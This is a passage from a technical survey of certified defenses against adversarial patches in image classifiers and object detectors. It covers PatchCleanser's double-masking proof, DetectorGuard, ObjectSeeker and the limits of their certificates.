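The guarantee puts no condition on δ, so it covers any patch δ = G(z) that an attacker makes with an image generator G, including generators that nobody has built yet. If no patch can change the answer, then a picture of a dog or a flower can't change it, and neither can a low-contrast pattern or a patch designed around the defense.

Naturalistic patches are often weaker than unconstrained ones, but the proof must hold against the worst possible pattern. An operator who expects only natural-looking patches therefore gets no additional certificates.

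### Three earlier proofs

Chiang and colleagues, who broke LGS and Digital Watermarking, also built the first certified defense against patches, which uses interval bounds. The defender lets every pixel in the patch range from 0 to 1 and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could take. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no patch in that region can change the answer.

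The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones. Suppose two units output the value of the same patch pixel, and a third subtracts one from the other. The real result is always 0, but the calculation treats the two ranges as independent and allows anything from −1 to 1. This extra width builds up over the layers, so the developer has to train the network specially to keep the ranges narrow. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes this training as extremely compute-intensive and the method as limited to small networks and low-resolution images.

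McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, started from a simpler observation, that a patch completely hidden under a gray square can't affect the classifier. To defend against a patch 5 pixels square, they slide a gray square 7 pixels wide across the image one pixel at a time and record the classifier's label at each position. Wherever the patch is, there is a 3 by 3 block of neighboring positions at which the gray square hides it completely. If the classifier handles partly covered images well, all nine labels in that block are right. The basic version of the defense looks for blocks whose nine labels agree and raises an alarm if two such blocks have different labels.

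The defender can certify a clean image if the classifier predicts the right label whichever block is hidden. A patch can't affect the prediction when the block covering it is hidden, so that prediction stays correct. If hiding any other block produces a different label, the alarm goes off.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one setting of Minority Reports classified 90.6% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1%. Interval bounds classified 47.8% correctly and certified 30.3%. The comparison favors Minority Reports because it counts an alarm as a success, while interval bounds guarantee the classification itself.

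*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) limits how far a patch's influence can spread inside the network. A typical classifier combines many local features, each of which depends on a window of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50 this window is 483 pixels wide, larger than a whole 224-pixel image, so even a small patch can reach most of the features. PatchGuard uses networks with much smaller windows, such as 17 pixels. Such a window fits in 208 positions along each axis, and a patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 48 of them. Across both axes, the patch therefore reaches at most about 5% of all possible windows.

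An attacker who controls so few features has to give them very large values to change the prediction. PatchGuard detects and masks features with abnormally large values, and smaller ones may not outweigh the rest of the image. It also searches for anomalies, but in the patch's effect on the classifier, and its proof covers the case where the search misses them.

However, the small windows make objects harder to recognize. On ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image, the best version of PatchGuard classified 54.6% of clean images correctly and certified 26.0%. Ordinary classifiers at the time classified between 80% and 90% of clean images correctly.

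### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser masks the image instead of the features inside the network, so it works with any classifier. It uses a set of square masks, chosen so that at least one of them completely covers the patch wherever the patch is. The defense then proceeds as follows:

1. Apply each mask to the image in turn and record the classifier's label. If all the labels agree, return that label.
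2. If they disagree, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label, keep it in place, and add every mask in the set in turn. If all the resulting labels match the one under the first mask, return it.
3. If no label passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a dog as a cat, and only one of 36 masks covers the patch. The first round might give "cat" for 34 masks, "fox" for one, and "dog" for the one that covers the patch. A majority vote would return "cat".

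PatchCleanser instead keeps the mask that gave "fox" in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. One of these covers the patch and changes the label to "dog", so the labels disagree and the defense rejects "fox". It then repeats the test with the mask that gave "dog". That mask already hides the patch, so every second mask also gives "dog", and PatchCleanser returns that label.

This works only if the classifier still recognizes the dog with two masks on the picture. The condition for a certificate is therefore

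f(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y for every pair of masks m₁ and m₂ in the set,

where f is the classifier without its defense, x is the clean image, and each m is 0 inside the mask and 1 elsewhere. The pairs include each mask combined with itself, which amounts to a single mask. The defender checks the condition on clean test images and doesn't need to create a patch.

### Why no patch can change the answer

Suppose an image x meets the condition, and an attacker adds any patch of the permitted size to produce x′. Let m* be a mask that covers the patch. Since x and x′ differ only under m*, they are identical once m* is applied, with or without a second mask. By the condition, every masked version of x′ that includes m* therefore gets the right label, y.

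PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways, and none of them can give a wrong one:

- **All first-round labels agree.** One of them is the label under m*, which is y, so the shared label is y.
- **A minority label passes the second round.** To pass, it must match the label under every second mask. One of those masks is m*, which gives y, so the label is y.
- **No minority label passes, and the defense returns the most common label.** Suppose that label were wrong. The label under m* is y, so y would be in the minority and the defense would have tested m* in the second round. Every second mask would have given y, and the defense would already have returned it. The most common label must therefore be y.

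The proof holds even if the attacker fools the classifier on every masked image except those where the mask covers the patch. It doesn't depend on hidden gradients or on keeping the defense secret, because an attacker who knows the masks, the classifier and the algorithm still can't change any pixels outside the patch.

### The masks for a 224-pixel image

Let n be the width of the image, q the width of the patch, and k the number of mask positions along each axis. Xiang and colleagues calculate the step s between masks and the mask width w as

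s = ⌈(n − q + 1)/k⌉ and w = q + s − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the area) and six positions per axis. The step is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and the mask width is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99 and 132, and the last one starts at 160 so that it ends at the edge of the image. Using all combinations of horizontal and vertical positions gives 36 masks.

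Listing the patches that each mask covers confirms the formula. A 32-pixel patch can start anywhere from pixel 0 to pixel 192, and a mask covers it if the patch starts at most 32 pixels after the mask does:

| Mask starts at | Covers patches that start at |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0–32 |
| 33 | 33–65 |
| 66 | 66–98 |
| 99 | 99–131 |
| 132 | 132–164 |
| 160 | 160–192 |

There are no gaps horizontally or vertically, so at least one of the 36 masks covers the patch wherever it is. Masks one pixel narrower would break the proof. A patch starting at pixel 32 reaches pixel 63, but a 63-pixel mask starting at 0 would end at pixel 62, and the next mask starts at 33, so each would leave one column of the patch visible.

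Each mask hides about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch, and two masks can hide about 16%. More mask positions per axis would allow smaller masks but require more runs of the classifier.

Certifying an image takes 36 runs for the single masks and 36 × 35/2 = 630 for the pairs, or 666 in total. Classifying an image can also take up to 666 runs, but 36 are enough if the first round is unanimous, as it usually is on a clean image. In the example with the dog and the fox, PatchCleanser needs at most 105 different masked images.

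Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks on one graphics card. That is far quicker than PAD's 32 seconds but still allows only one or two frames per second. They suggest checking only some video frames or spreading the masked images over several cards. Their fastest setting took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images instead of 62.2%. It presumably used four masks, the fewest they tried. With four masks, there are two positions per axis, and each mask is 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the picture.

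### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defense classifies correctly and certifies. In 2021, PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, using a vision transformer as the classifier. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defense.

Certified accuracy fell as the patch grew, from 66.4% for patches covering 1% of the image to 59.0% for 3%, 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels square, and 20.5% for one 112 pixels square, which covers a quarter of the image. It also depends on how many classes there are and how alike they look. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, PatchCleanser certified 96.4% of images against a 2% patch. A dog with its head covered may still be easy to tell from a truck, but not from another breed of dog.

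Later papers report these figures for ImageNet and a patch of about 2%:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| MSGreedyCutout | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4 | 41.2 |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 |
| CertMask | 84.5 | 75.5 |

MSGreedyCutout builds on PatchCleanser by improving how the classifier learns to handle covered images. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser. VOT-CrossCert is a smoothing method, which means it combines predictions from separate pieces of the image. The figures for MSGreedyCutout come from *CertMask*, and those for PatchCURE, VOT-CrossCert and MRCert come from *MRCert*. Small differences between the figures mean little because the papers use different classifiers.

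CertMask's 75.5% would be a large advance, but the proof behind it is incomplete. Its masks are 48 pixels wide and arranged so that six of them cover a patch in any position. The defense applies each mask once, in a single round. If the predicted labels disagree, it returns a label that occurs exactly six times, or the most common label if there is none. The paper's four theorems prove how many masks are needed to cover every patch position, but not that this rule returns the right label.

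CertMask's rule can fail. By the paper's formula, a 32-pixel patch requires 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch give the right label, and the attacker lets one other mask give it too but makes the remaining 1,169 all give the same wrong label. The right label then occurs seven times and no label occurs exactly six times, so CertMask returns the wrong one. Coverage alone does not rule this out, so the 75.5% should not be grouped with the other certified accuracies.

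The 1,176 masks also weaken the claim that CertMask needs less computation than PatchCleanser. CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But PatchCleanser needs 36 masks, and even its worst case of 666 runs is well below 1,176.

Excluding CertMask, the highest certified accuracy in the table is 64.9%, less than three points above PatchCleanser's result from 2021. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the double-masking method to classifiers that give an image several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label classifiers.

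Certification time has not fallen much either. *MRCert* reports 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, compared with 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser. Both work out to between two and three seconds per image. The developer certifies once for each model and patch size, not every time a camera takes a picture.

### Training the classifier to cope with masks

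A valid proof is of little use if the classifier can't recognize masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, the defense certified only 4.8% of the signs, although the classifier correctly classified 99.2% of them when nothing was covered.

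The problem was that masks could hide the symbol in the middle of the sign. A smaller network misclassified about 3% of images with a mask near the border, but 50% to 59% with each of the four central masks. With the digits hidden, speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same, and the network got no certificates for the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. One wrong label among the 666 loses the certificate, so a weakness in the center affects almost every image.

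Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on signs covered with random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, drawing one mask from the central part of the grid half the time. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defense fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The proof remained valid because it holds for any classifier and they had changed only the classifier.

A network that recognizes a speed limit when the number is masked may use any parts of the digits that remain visible, or it may have learned something about the surroundings in this collection of photographs. A certificate guarantees that a patch can't change the answer, but not that the classifier uses sensible evidence. The classifier might do worse on photographs from other roads.

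### Detecting an attack without recovering the answer

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, meaning it returns the right label despite the patch. Minority Reports provides certified detection, a weaker guarantee that any patch causing a wrong answer also triggers an alarm. An attacker can still disable a detection system by setting off the alarm every time. This is less of a problem at a checkpoint, where a guard can respond to an alarm by looking at the person, than in a driverless car, which has no such fallback.

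Detection is easier to certify because one round of masks is enough. If the model labels the clean image correctly under every mask, the mask that covers a patch restores the right label, so any patch that causes a wrong answer also causes a disagreement between predictions. When Xiang and colleagues ran both defenses with the same masks on ImageNet, Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, but that setting reduced clean accuracy somewhat. When both defenses had a clean accuracy of about 84%, each certified around 60% of images.

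*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiCert, a defense that certifies a larger share of images by making the alarm more sensitive. HiCert raises an alarm if any masked version gets a different label from the whole image or if the classifier's confidence in any masked version is below a threshold. It can certify an image even when some masks lead to a wrong label, as long as the classifier has low confidence in those labels.

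An attacker who wants a wrong label without an alarm needs every masked version of the image to give that label with high confidence, including the version in which the mask covers the patch. But that version is identical to a masked clean image, and HiCert has already checked that it gives either the right label or a wrong one with low confidence, both of which set off the alarm.

The drawback is many false alarms. The table shows results on ImageNet with a 2% patch. The classifier is right on 82.5% of clean images, so no defense can exceed that figure. The false alarm rate is the share of correctly classified clean images that trigger an alarm.

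| Detection defense | Certified accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement under every mask | 69.3 | 16.0 |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0 | 48.6 |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4 | 83.4 |

At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every image that the classifier gets right, but almost half of these set off an alarm when there is no patch, and at 0.9 most of them do. A detector that always raised an alarm would certify every image, so certified detection rates mean little without the false alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems should accept more false alarms. That may be right where each alarm is easy to check, but an operator who gets alarms on half the images will probably start to ignore them.

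### Images without a certificate

PatchCleanser fails to certify 37.9% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, but an attacker can't necessarily succeed on all of them. It misclassifies 16.1% of images even without a patch. It classifies the remaining 21.8% correctly without a patch, but can't prove that it would still do so with one.

An image loses its certificate if any of its 666 masked versions gets the wrong label. Suppose this happens only when one mask covers a bird's head and another covers its tail. To exploit the failure, an attacker would have to put the patch under one of those two masks, where no other mask covers it. The patch would also have to cause wrong labels on enough of the other masked versions. The proof assumes that the attacker can control all of those labels at will, but a real patch may not be able to. McCoyd and colleagues make a similar assumption for Minority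 Reports, and they suspect that many of the images they can't certify are safe.

The lower limit that a certificate gives on accuracy under attack can be far below the upper limit from a tested attack. The two limits are 60.0% and 85.7% for the specially trained traffic-sign classifier. For the normally trained one, they are 4.8% and 74.6%, so the attack failed on most of the signs that had no certificate.

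The upper limits may be much too high, though. Saxena and colleagues made their patches against the undefended classifier and put each one at a random position. An attacker who chose the position and took the masks into account would probably do better. Under this attack, their normally trained classifier scored slightly lower with PatchCleanser (74.6%) than without it (76.6%), because it misread so many masked signs.

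Attacks by Zhou and colleagues suggest that a missing certificate sometimes does mean that an image can be attacked successfully. On ImageNet, the defense that requires agreement under every mask left 30.7% of images uncertified against a 2% patch, and a real attack succeeded on more than a quarter of all images. But the classifier already got 17.5% of the images wrong, which made the attacker's job easier. On traffic signs, the same defense left 25.7% of images uncertified against a 2% patch, and attacks succeeded on 6.8% to 18.8% across the patch sizes tested. How much an operator can infer from a missing certificate therefore depends on the images and the classifier.

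### Certificates for images from a live camera

PatchCleanser certifies labeled test images that are known to be clean. The result estimates how often the defense will withstand an attack, but it does not guarantee a correct answer on a new photograph, because the operator knows neither the right label nor whether the photograph already contains a patch.

*MRCert* shows that a new photograph can't be certified after a successful patch attack if certification requires all its masked versions to get the same label as the whole picture. If the patch changes the label from "dog" to "cat", the mask that covers the patch changes it back to "dog", so the labels disagree. PatchCleanser can still return "dog", but it can't certify that answer.

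MRCert avoids this problem by using up to four masks at once. For a photograph that may already contain a patch, it searches for a first mask that gives a label which stays the same when any three more masks are added. Four masks are enough to handle both the existing patch and a second one that an attacker could in theory add.

One test used ImageNet photographs with 32-by-32-pixel patches, all of which fooled the undefended classifier. MRCert returned and certified the right label for 24.8% of the photographs, while PatchCURE certified none. PatchCURE returned the right label more often, for 62.2% of the photographs compared with 49.0% for MRCert. MRCert's extra masks also lower its certified accuracy on clean images, which is 39.5% compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE.

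Even this certificate guarantees only that the patch did not change the defense's label. If the defense would have labeled the dog "wolf" without the patch, MRCert may certify that wrong label.

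## Certified object detection and the limits of certificates

PatchCleanser's proof protects one label for the whole image, but an attacker hiding from an object detector only has to spoil the boxes around one person. A certificate for an object detector therefore covers one object in one image. Researchers report certified recall, the share of labeled objects for which the proof succeeds.

Certifying a detector is harder than certifying a classifier, partly because errors add up. A detector examines thousands of regions in each image, so a certified classifier that wrongly reported an object in 1% of regions would produce many false boxes per image. A patch can also shrink or shift a box without removing it, so the defender has to decide how much of a person a box must cover to count as a detection.

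Masks can also hide the objects a detector needs to find. A mask over 8% of a photograph of a dog usually leaves most of the dog visible, but in a street scene it can hide a whole pedestrian. In COCO, 47.2% of the objects are smaller than 1% of the picture. A patch of that size could cover many of them completely, and no defense can find an object with no visible pixels.

### DetectorGuard

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) introduced the first certified defense against patches that hide objects from detectors. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that is harder to fool because it processes the image in small windows, each 33 pixels wide, with a new one starting every 8 pixels. In an image 416 pixels square, a patch 32 pixels square touches at most ⌈(32 + 33 − 1)/8⌉ = 8 windows along each axis, or 64 of the 2,304 in total.

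The second network scores each window for evidence of an object, and DetectorGuard sets any negative score to zero, so a hiding patch can at most erase the evidence in the windows it touches. DetectorGuard adds up the evidence over groups of neighboring windows and keeps the places above a threshold. It then removes the evidence inside each box from the ordinary detector and raises an alarm if a large enough cluster remains.

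The second network misses many objects even in clean images, but this does little harm because DetectorGuard keeps any box the ordinary detector draws where the second network finds nothing. With YOLOv4, AP on clean images fell by half a point or less on two standard photo datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 4.0% of the PASCAL VOC images and 1.6% of the COCO images.

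To certify a person, the developer takes each permitted patch position, sets the scores of all the windows the patch touches to zero, and checks whether the remaining evidence inside the person's box still forms a cluster. If a cluster remains for every position, no permitted patch can remove the person's box without triggering the alarm.

DetectorGuard guarantees that it will either detect part of the object or raise an alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover the label, so a box labeled "teddy bear" around a person would satisfy it. A box labeled "sofa" around the entire room would also satisfy it, because that box would account for all the evidence of objects. An attacker can also trigger alarms at will by adding evidence of an object where there is none.

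### ObjectSeeker

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, returned to masking, and their defense gives an answer instead of an alarm:

1. Draw 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, cover everything on one side and run the object detector on the rest, then do the same for the other side. This takes 120 masked images.
3. Run the detector on the uncovered image as well. Discard a box from a masked image if a box with the same label from the uncovered image covers more than 60% of it.
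4. Sort the remaining boxes into groups that largely overlap, and merge each group into one box.

Wherever a single patch is, some of the lines run beside it. Masking the side of such a line that contains the patch hides the whole patch, but it may also hide much of the person.

Suppose a person 170 cm tall appears in an image 416 pixels square, in a box 100 pixels wide and 300 tall whose top left corner is 150 pixels from the left edge and 60 from the top. The person wears a print 30 cm wide and 40 cm tall, the size Hu and colleagues used for most of their tests. It measures about 53 by 71 pixels, and its top edge is 60 pixels below the top of the box. The lines are 14 pixels apart. The masks that hide the print leave at best one of these parts of the person visible:

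- the lower 55%, roughly the hips and legs
- the top 17%, mostly the head
- a strip 18 pixels wide on one side or 12 pixels wide on the other.

ObjectSeeker can certify this person only if the detector recognizes a person from one of these parts and does the same for every other position the attacker could choose for the print.

Step 3 complicates the proof because the attacker controls the boxes on the uncovered image and can use them to get a good box discarded. Let o be the person's true box and b the box found on a masked image without the patch. A box that causes b to be discarded must cover more than 60% of b. In the worst case, that 60% includes every part of b that lies outside the person. The final output therefore always contains a box with the right label that covers more than

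(0.6·|b| − |b∖o|) / |o|

of the person, where |·| means area and b∖o is the part of b outside o. If b fits the lower 55% of the person exactly, the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 0.55, or 33%.

In their main results, Xiang and colleagues count an object as certified whenever this share is above zero, so a box that covers a small part of the person is enough. The guarantee also does not limit the size of the box. They acknowledge that a box covering the whole image would meet their definition, although it would only show that a person is somewhere in the image. A variant of ObjectSeeker guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only when the patch is far from the object.

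### Certified recall by patch position

The table gives certified recall for the YOLOR object detector against one square patch covering 1% of the image. A patch is on the object if any part of it lies inside the object's box, far away if the gap between it and the object exceeds 10% of the image's width and height, and near otherwise.

| Data | Defense | Far | Near | On the object |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
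| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, any label | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, right label | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, any label | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, right label | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

Xiang and colleagues set the detectors to find 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects when there is no patch, so certified recall cannot exceed those figures. Xiang and Mittal originally reported lower certified recall for DetectorGuard on VOC, even with a smaller patch. It was 24.6% when the patch was far from the object, 18.6% when it was near and 7.5% when it was on the object. But they used YOLOv4, a sample of 500 images and different distance limits.

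Only the last column applies to a patch on a T-shirt. In that column, ObjectSeeker certifies fewer than one object in five, compared with more than half of VOC objects when the patch is far from the object. The last column also applies when the attacker can put the patch anywhere, because positions on the object are the hardest to defend. The higher figures apply to a poster on a wall or a sticker on a lamppost.

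The figures are also low because some objects are small, and a plain gray square could hide many of these as well as an adversarial patch could. In the DetectorGuard tests, certified recall was higher for classes of larger objects, reaching about 60% for dogs in VOC when the patch was near the object. None of these results is for people alone, so they give only a rough idea of how many pedestrians either defense could protect.

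The certificates may also understate protection against printed patches. The proofs assume the attacker can choose any pixel values, whereas a printed patch has to remain effective after ink, lighting and the camera alter its colors.

### Certified and empirical defenses in one benchmark

Zheng and colleagues compared the two certified defenses with nine empirical ones against T-SEA patches, which do not look natural. The table shows person AP for part of that comparison.

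| Defense | One patch, YOLOv3 | One patch, Faster R-CNN | Two patches, YOLOv3 | Two patches, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.20 | 43.67 | 29.83 | 41.04 |
| SAC | 61.92 | 67.35 | 58.51 | 65.62 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 70.63 | 68.32 | 70.04 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 71.45 | 68.91 | 71.03 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.92 | 85.23 | 84.14 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 86.12 | 84.04 | 83.57 |

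NAPGuard and NutNet did much better against these patches than the certified defenses did. An operator who expected only ready-made T-SEA patches would have good reason to choose one of these two defenses.

But these scores do not show which defense has the stronger guarantee. The attackers trained the patches on undefended object detectors, so none of the defenses faced a patch designed to beat it. Adaptive attacks by Zhang and colleagues lowered NAPGuard's person AP far below these scores. A stronger patch might lower it further, because NAPGuard has no proven minimum above zero. ObjectSeeker's certified recall is a proven minimum, though it is low for patches worn on the body. The benchmark comparison also includes no naturalistic patches, so it does not show how either certified defense scores against them.

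AP also measures something different from what the certified defenses guarantee. Suppose ObjectSeeker detects the person in the earlier example only from the head and draws a box around the top 17% of the body. This could satisfy the guarantee, but the IoU is 0.17, so AP counts the box as a false positive and the person as missed.

DetectorGuard's score is even harder to interpret. The defense never adds or moves a box, so its boxes alone could not have raised AP from 32.20 to 68.50. The comparison must have given some credit for alarms or left out the images that triggered them, but the test description does not explain how alarms were handled.

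Zheng and colleagues write that ObjectSeeker needs the number and size of the patches to be specified. They are right about the number, but the developer has to specify the size only to calculate certificates. When the defense is running, it uses the same 120 masks whatever the patch size. Chattopadhyay and colleagues correctly describe the masking as requiring no knowledge of the patch's shape, size or location.

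The two-patch scores are another reason not to treat AP as a guarantee. ObjectSeeker's AP on YOLOv3 fell by only 0.25 points with two patches, but the proof for its standard masks covers only one patch.

### Patch size and distance from the camera

The certificates express patch size as a share of the image, but a print on a shirt has a fixed size relative to its wearer. If a 170 cm tall person fills a fraction h of a square image's height, a 30 by 40 cm print covers about 0.042h² of the image. The table compares this print with a patch covering 1% of the image, assuming the person's bounding box is three times as tall as it is wide.

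| Person's height as a share of image height | Print as a share of the image | 1% patch as a share of the person's box |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.3% | 48% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 12% |
| 75% | 2.3% | 5% |
| 100% | 4.2% | 3% |

The 1% certificates therefore apply to this print only until the person fills about half the height of the image, after which the print is too large. For a distant person, they guard against a larger patch than the operator needs, since a 1% patch would cover half of the person while the print always covers about an eighth. A certificate that scaled the patch size with the size of the person would be more informative, but neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker reports such results.

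The operator can handle close-ups by certifying against a larger patch. Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with patches covering up to 10% of the image, more than twice what this print covers on a person who fills the image from top to bottom. As the patches grew, certified recall fell gradually for patches on the object and barely changed for patches elsewhere. Certification is therefore still possible with a larger print, but the operator gets fewer certificates.

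PatchCleanser is less flexible because its masks must be wide enough to cover the patch. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Architecture-Agnostic Iterative Black-Box Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches*, criticize certified classifiers for needing the patch size in advance and propose a method meant for cases where the defender does not know it. Even without this requirement, the proof still has a size limit because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, nobody can certify a defense against a patch of unlimited size.

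A patch's shape affects ObjectSeeker's certified recall less than its size does. When rectangular patches covering 1% of the image were on the object, certified recall ranged from 16.8 to 21.3 across proportions from 16:1 to 1:16. A certificate for a rectangle also covers every shape that fits inside it, such as the outline of a dog or a flower.

### Does a natural look require a larger patch?

The proofs don't depend on a patch's appearance, but appearance could indirectly affect whether they apply. If naturalistic patches are weaker, an attacker may need a larger one to evade detection, and that patch may exceed the certified size.

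Earlier results support the first part of this argument. In Hu and colleagues' tests on six object detectors, GAN patches left AP about seven points higher on average than Thys and colleagues' patch did. The GAN patches became stronger as they grew, and on YOLOv4-tiny, AP fell by about 11 points when the scale rose from 0.20 to 0.25. If that trend is typical, an attacker could close the seven-point gap by raising the scale from 0.20 to about 0.23, which would increase the patch's area by about a third if scale refers to length.

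This estimate is crude because it combines an average over six detectors with a curve from one, and because a larger patch hides more of the person whatever is printed on it. The difference between naturalistic and other patches was much larger in the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, which would imply a bigger increase in size, but their supplementary material doesn't give the size of the hiding patches relative to the people wearing them.

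The evidence does not show that the extra size takes naturalistic patches past a certified limit. None of the studies discussed here tested this directly by finding the smallest patch of each kind that hides a given person and comparing both with the largest patch size certified for that person. The sizes of published patches don't show the expected pattern either. Hu and colleagues' naturalistic print covers 1,200 square centimeters, while the unconstrained square of Thys and colleagues covers about 1,600. Both would exceed a 1% limit when the wearer is close to the camera.

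Patches made for classifiers fit the argument better. Doan and colleagues' flower patches were several times larger than the 1% to 3% of the image for which most certified accuracies are reported, whereas LaVAN did serious damage within that range. But Brown and colleagues' toaster patch, which did not look natural, was even larger in one test, so attackers also use large patches for other reasons. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy also falls gradually as the patch grows, rather than disappearing at a single size.

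A natural look may help more by making a large pattern acceptable to wear, as with the camouflage clothing that Zhang and colleagues tested. A mask that hides all of that clothing leaves little more than the head and hands, so a masking defense would have almost nothing from which to recognize a person. A garish outfit would defeat the masks just as well, but people would be more likely to notice it.

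### Patches in several places

The usual threat model allows one patch per image, so two accomplices wearing adversarial T-shirts fall outside it. If they stand on either side of a third person, no single ObjectSeeker mask can cover both shirts and leave that person visible, because masking the left or right side hides only one shirt.

At the NDSS security conference in 2024, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues presented DorPatch, which exploits this weakness to attack image classifiers. The patch consists of parts spread over the image, and they designed it to keep working when some parts are covered. They report that it evades both certified and empirical defenses.

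DorPatch does not contradict any of the masking proofs described here. PatchCleanser's proof requires at least one mask that covers everything the attacker has changed. If the parts of the patch are too far apart for any one mask to cover them all, the proof does not apply. A certificate for one large region containing all the parts would still hold, but that region is nearly the whole image when the parts are spread across it.

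Distributed patches are particularly troublesome for an operator who tries to certify photographs as they arrive. A simple check applies every mask and accepts the label if all the masked versions get the same one. If a distributed patch survives all the masks, the versions could all get the same wrong label, and the operator would treat it as certified. The check is reliable only if every incoming photograph is either clean or contains a patch of the kind the certificate covers, and the operator cannot determine that from the photograph alone.

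Defenders can extend the proofs to more patches by combining masks. For two patches, ObjectSeeker applies every pair of masks to the image, so the defender can hide the T-shirts on both sides and keep the person between them. Xiang and colleagues tested this with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. Compared with a single 1% patch, certified recall on VOC fell from 58.9 to 51.7 for patches far from the object, from 46.7 to 24.6 for patches near it, and from 18.0 to 5.1 for patches on it. The two-patch test used 40 basic masks instead of 120, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

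Xiang and Mittal found a similar effect with DetectorGuard on 50 VOC images. For patches on the object, certified recall was 8.7 with one 32×32-pixel patch but 5.0 with two 16×16-pixel patches, which together covered half the area. Splitting a patch can therefore help an attacker more than enlarging it.

These two-patch figures are not full certificates, because an attacker could choose a pair of positions that the teams did not check. There are so many pairs that both teams checked only a sample, one in 16 for DetectorGuard and one in 2,500 for ObjectSeeker.

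For classifiers, *MRCert* explains that a defense like PatchCleanser needs up to four masks at once to handle two patches. With the 36 masks from the earlier example, the number of masked images to check would rise from 666 to 66,711, and four masks could hide about a third of the picture. MRCert does not certify photographs with two patches. It can detect that a photograph contains more than one patch, and this detection is guaranteed if the clean version keeps its label under every combination of four masks. When it does detect more than one, it withholds the certificate and returns its best guess.

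*SpaNN* describes a patch detector designed for images with several patches, which does not need to know the number of patches in advance. The defense is empirical and has no certificate.

### Running cost

DetectorGuard needs little computation. With YOLOv4 on VOC images, the ordinary detector took 54.0 milliseconds per image and the second network took 48.5. The whole defense took 54.2 milliseconds when both ran at the same time on two graphics cards. ObjectSeeker runs the object detector 121 times per image in its standard setting. Xiang and colleagues report that eight graphics cards made it 6.6 times faster and that further optimizations brought it to 40 milliseconds per image, or 25 frames per second. DetectorGuard certified more objects than ObjectSeeker when both were limited to less than about 20 times the undefended detector's computation.

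Certified classifiers face the same trade-off. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report in *PatchCURE* that the strongest ones need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. PatchCURE's settings let the developer trade some certified accuracy or clean accuracy for speed. Protecting against a second patch increases the computation again. Combining ObjectSeeker's 120 masks in pairs gives up to 7,260 masked images for each photograph, although some of the pairs are redundant.
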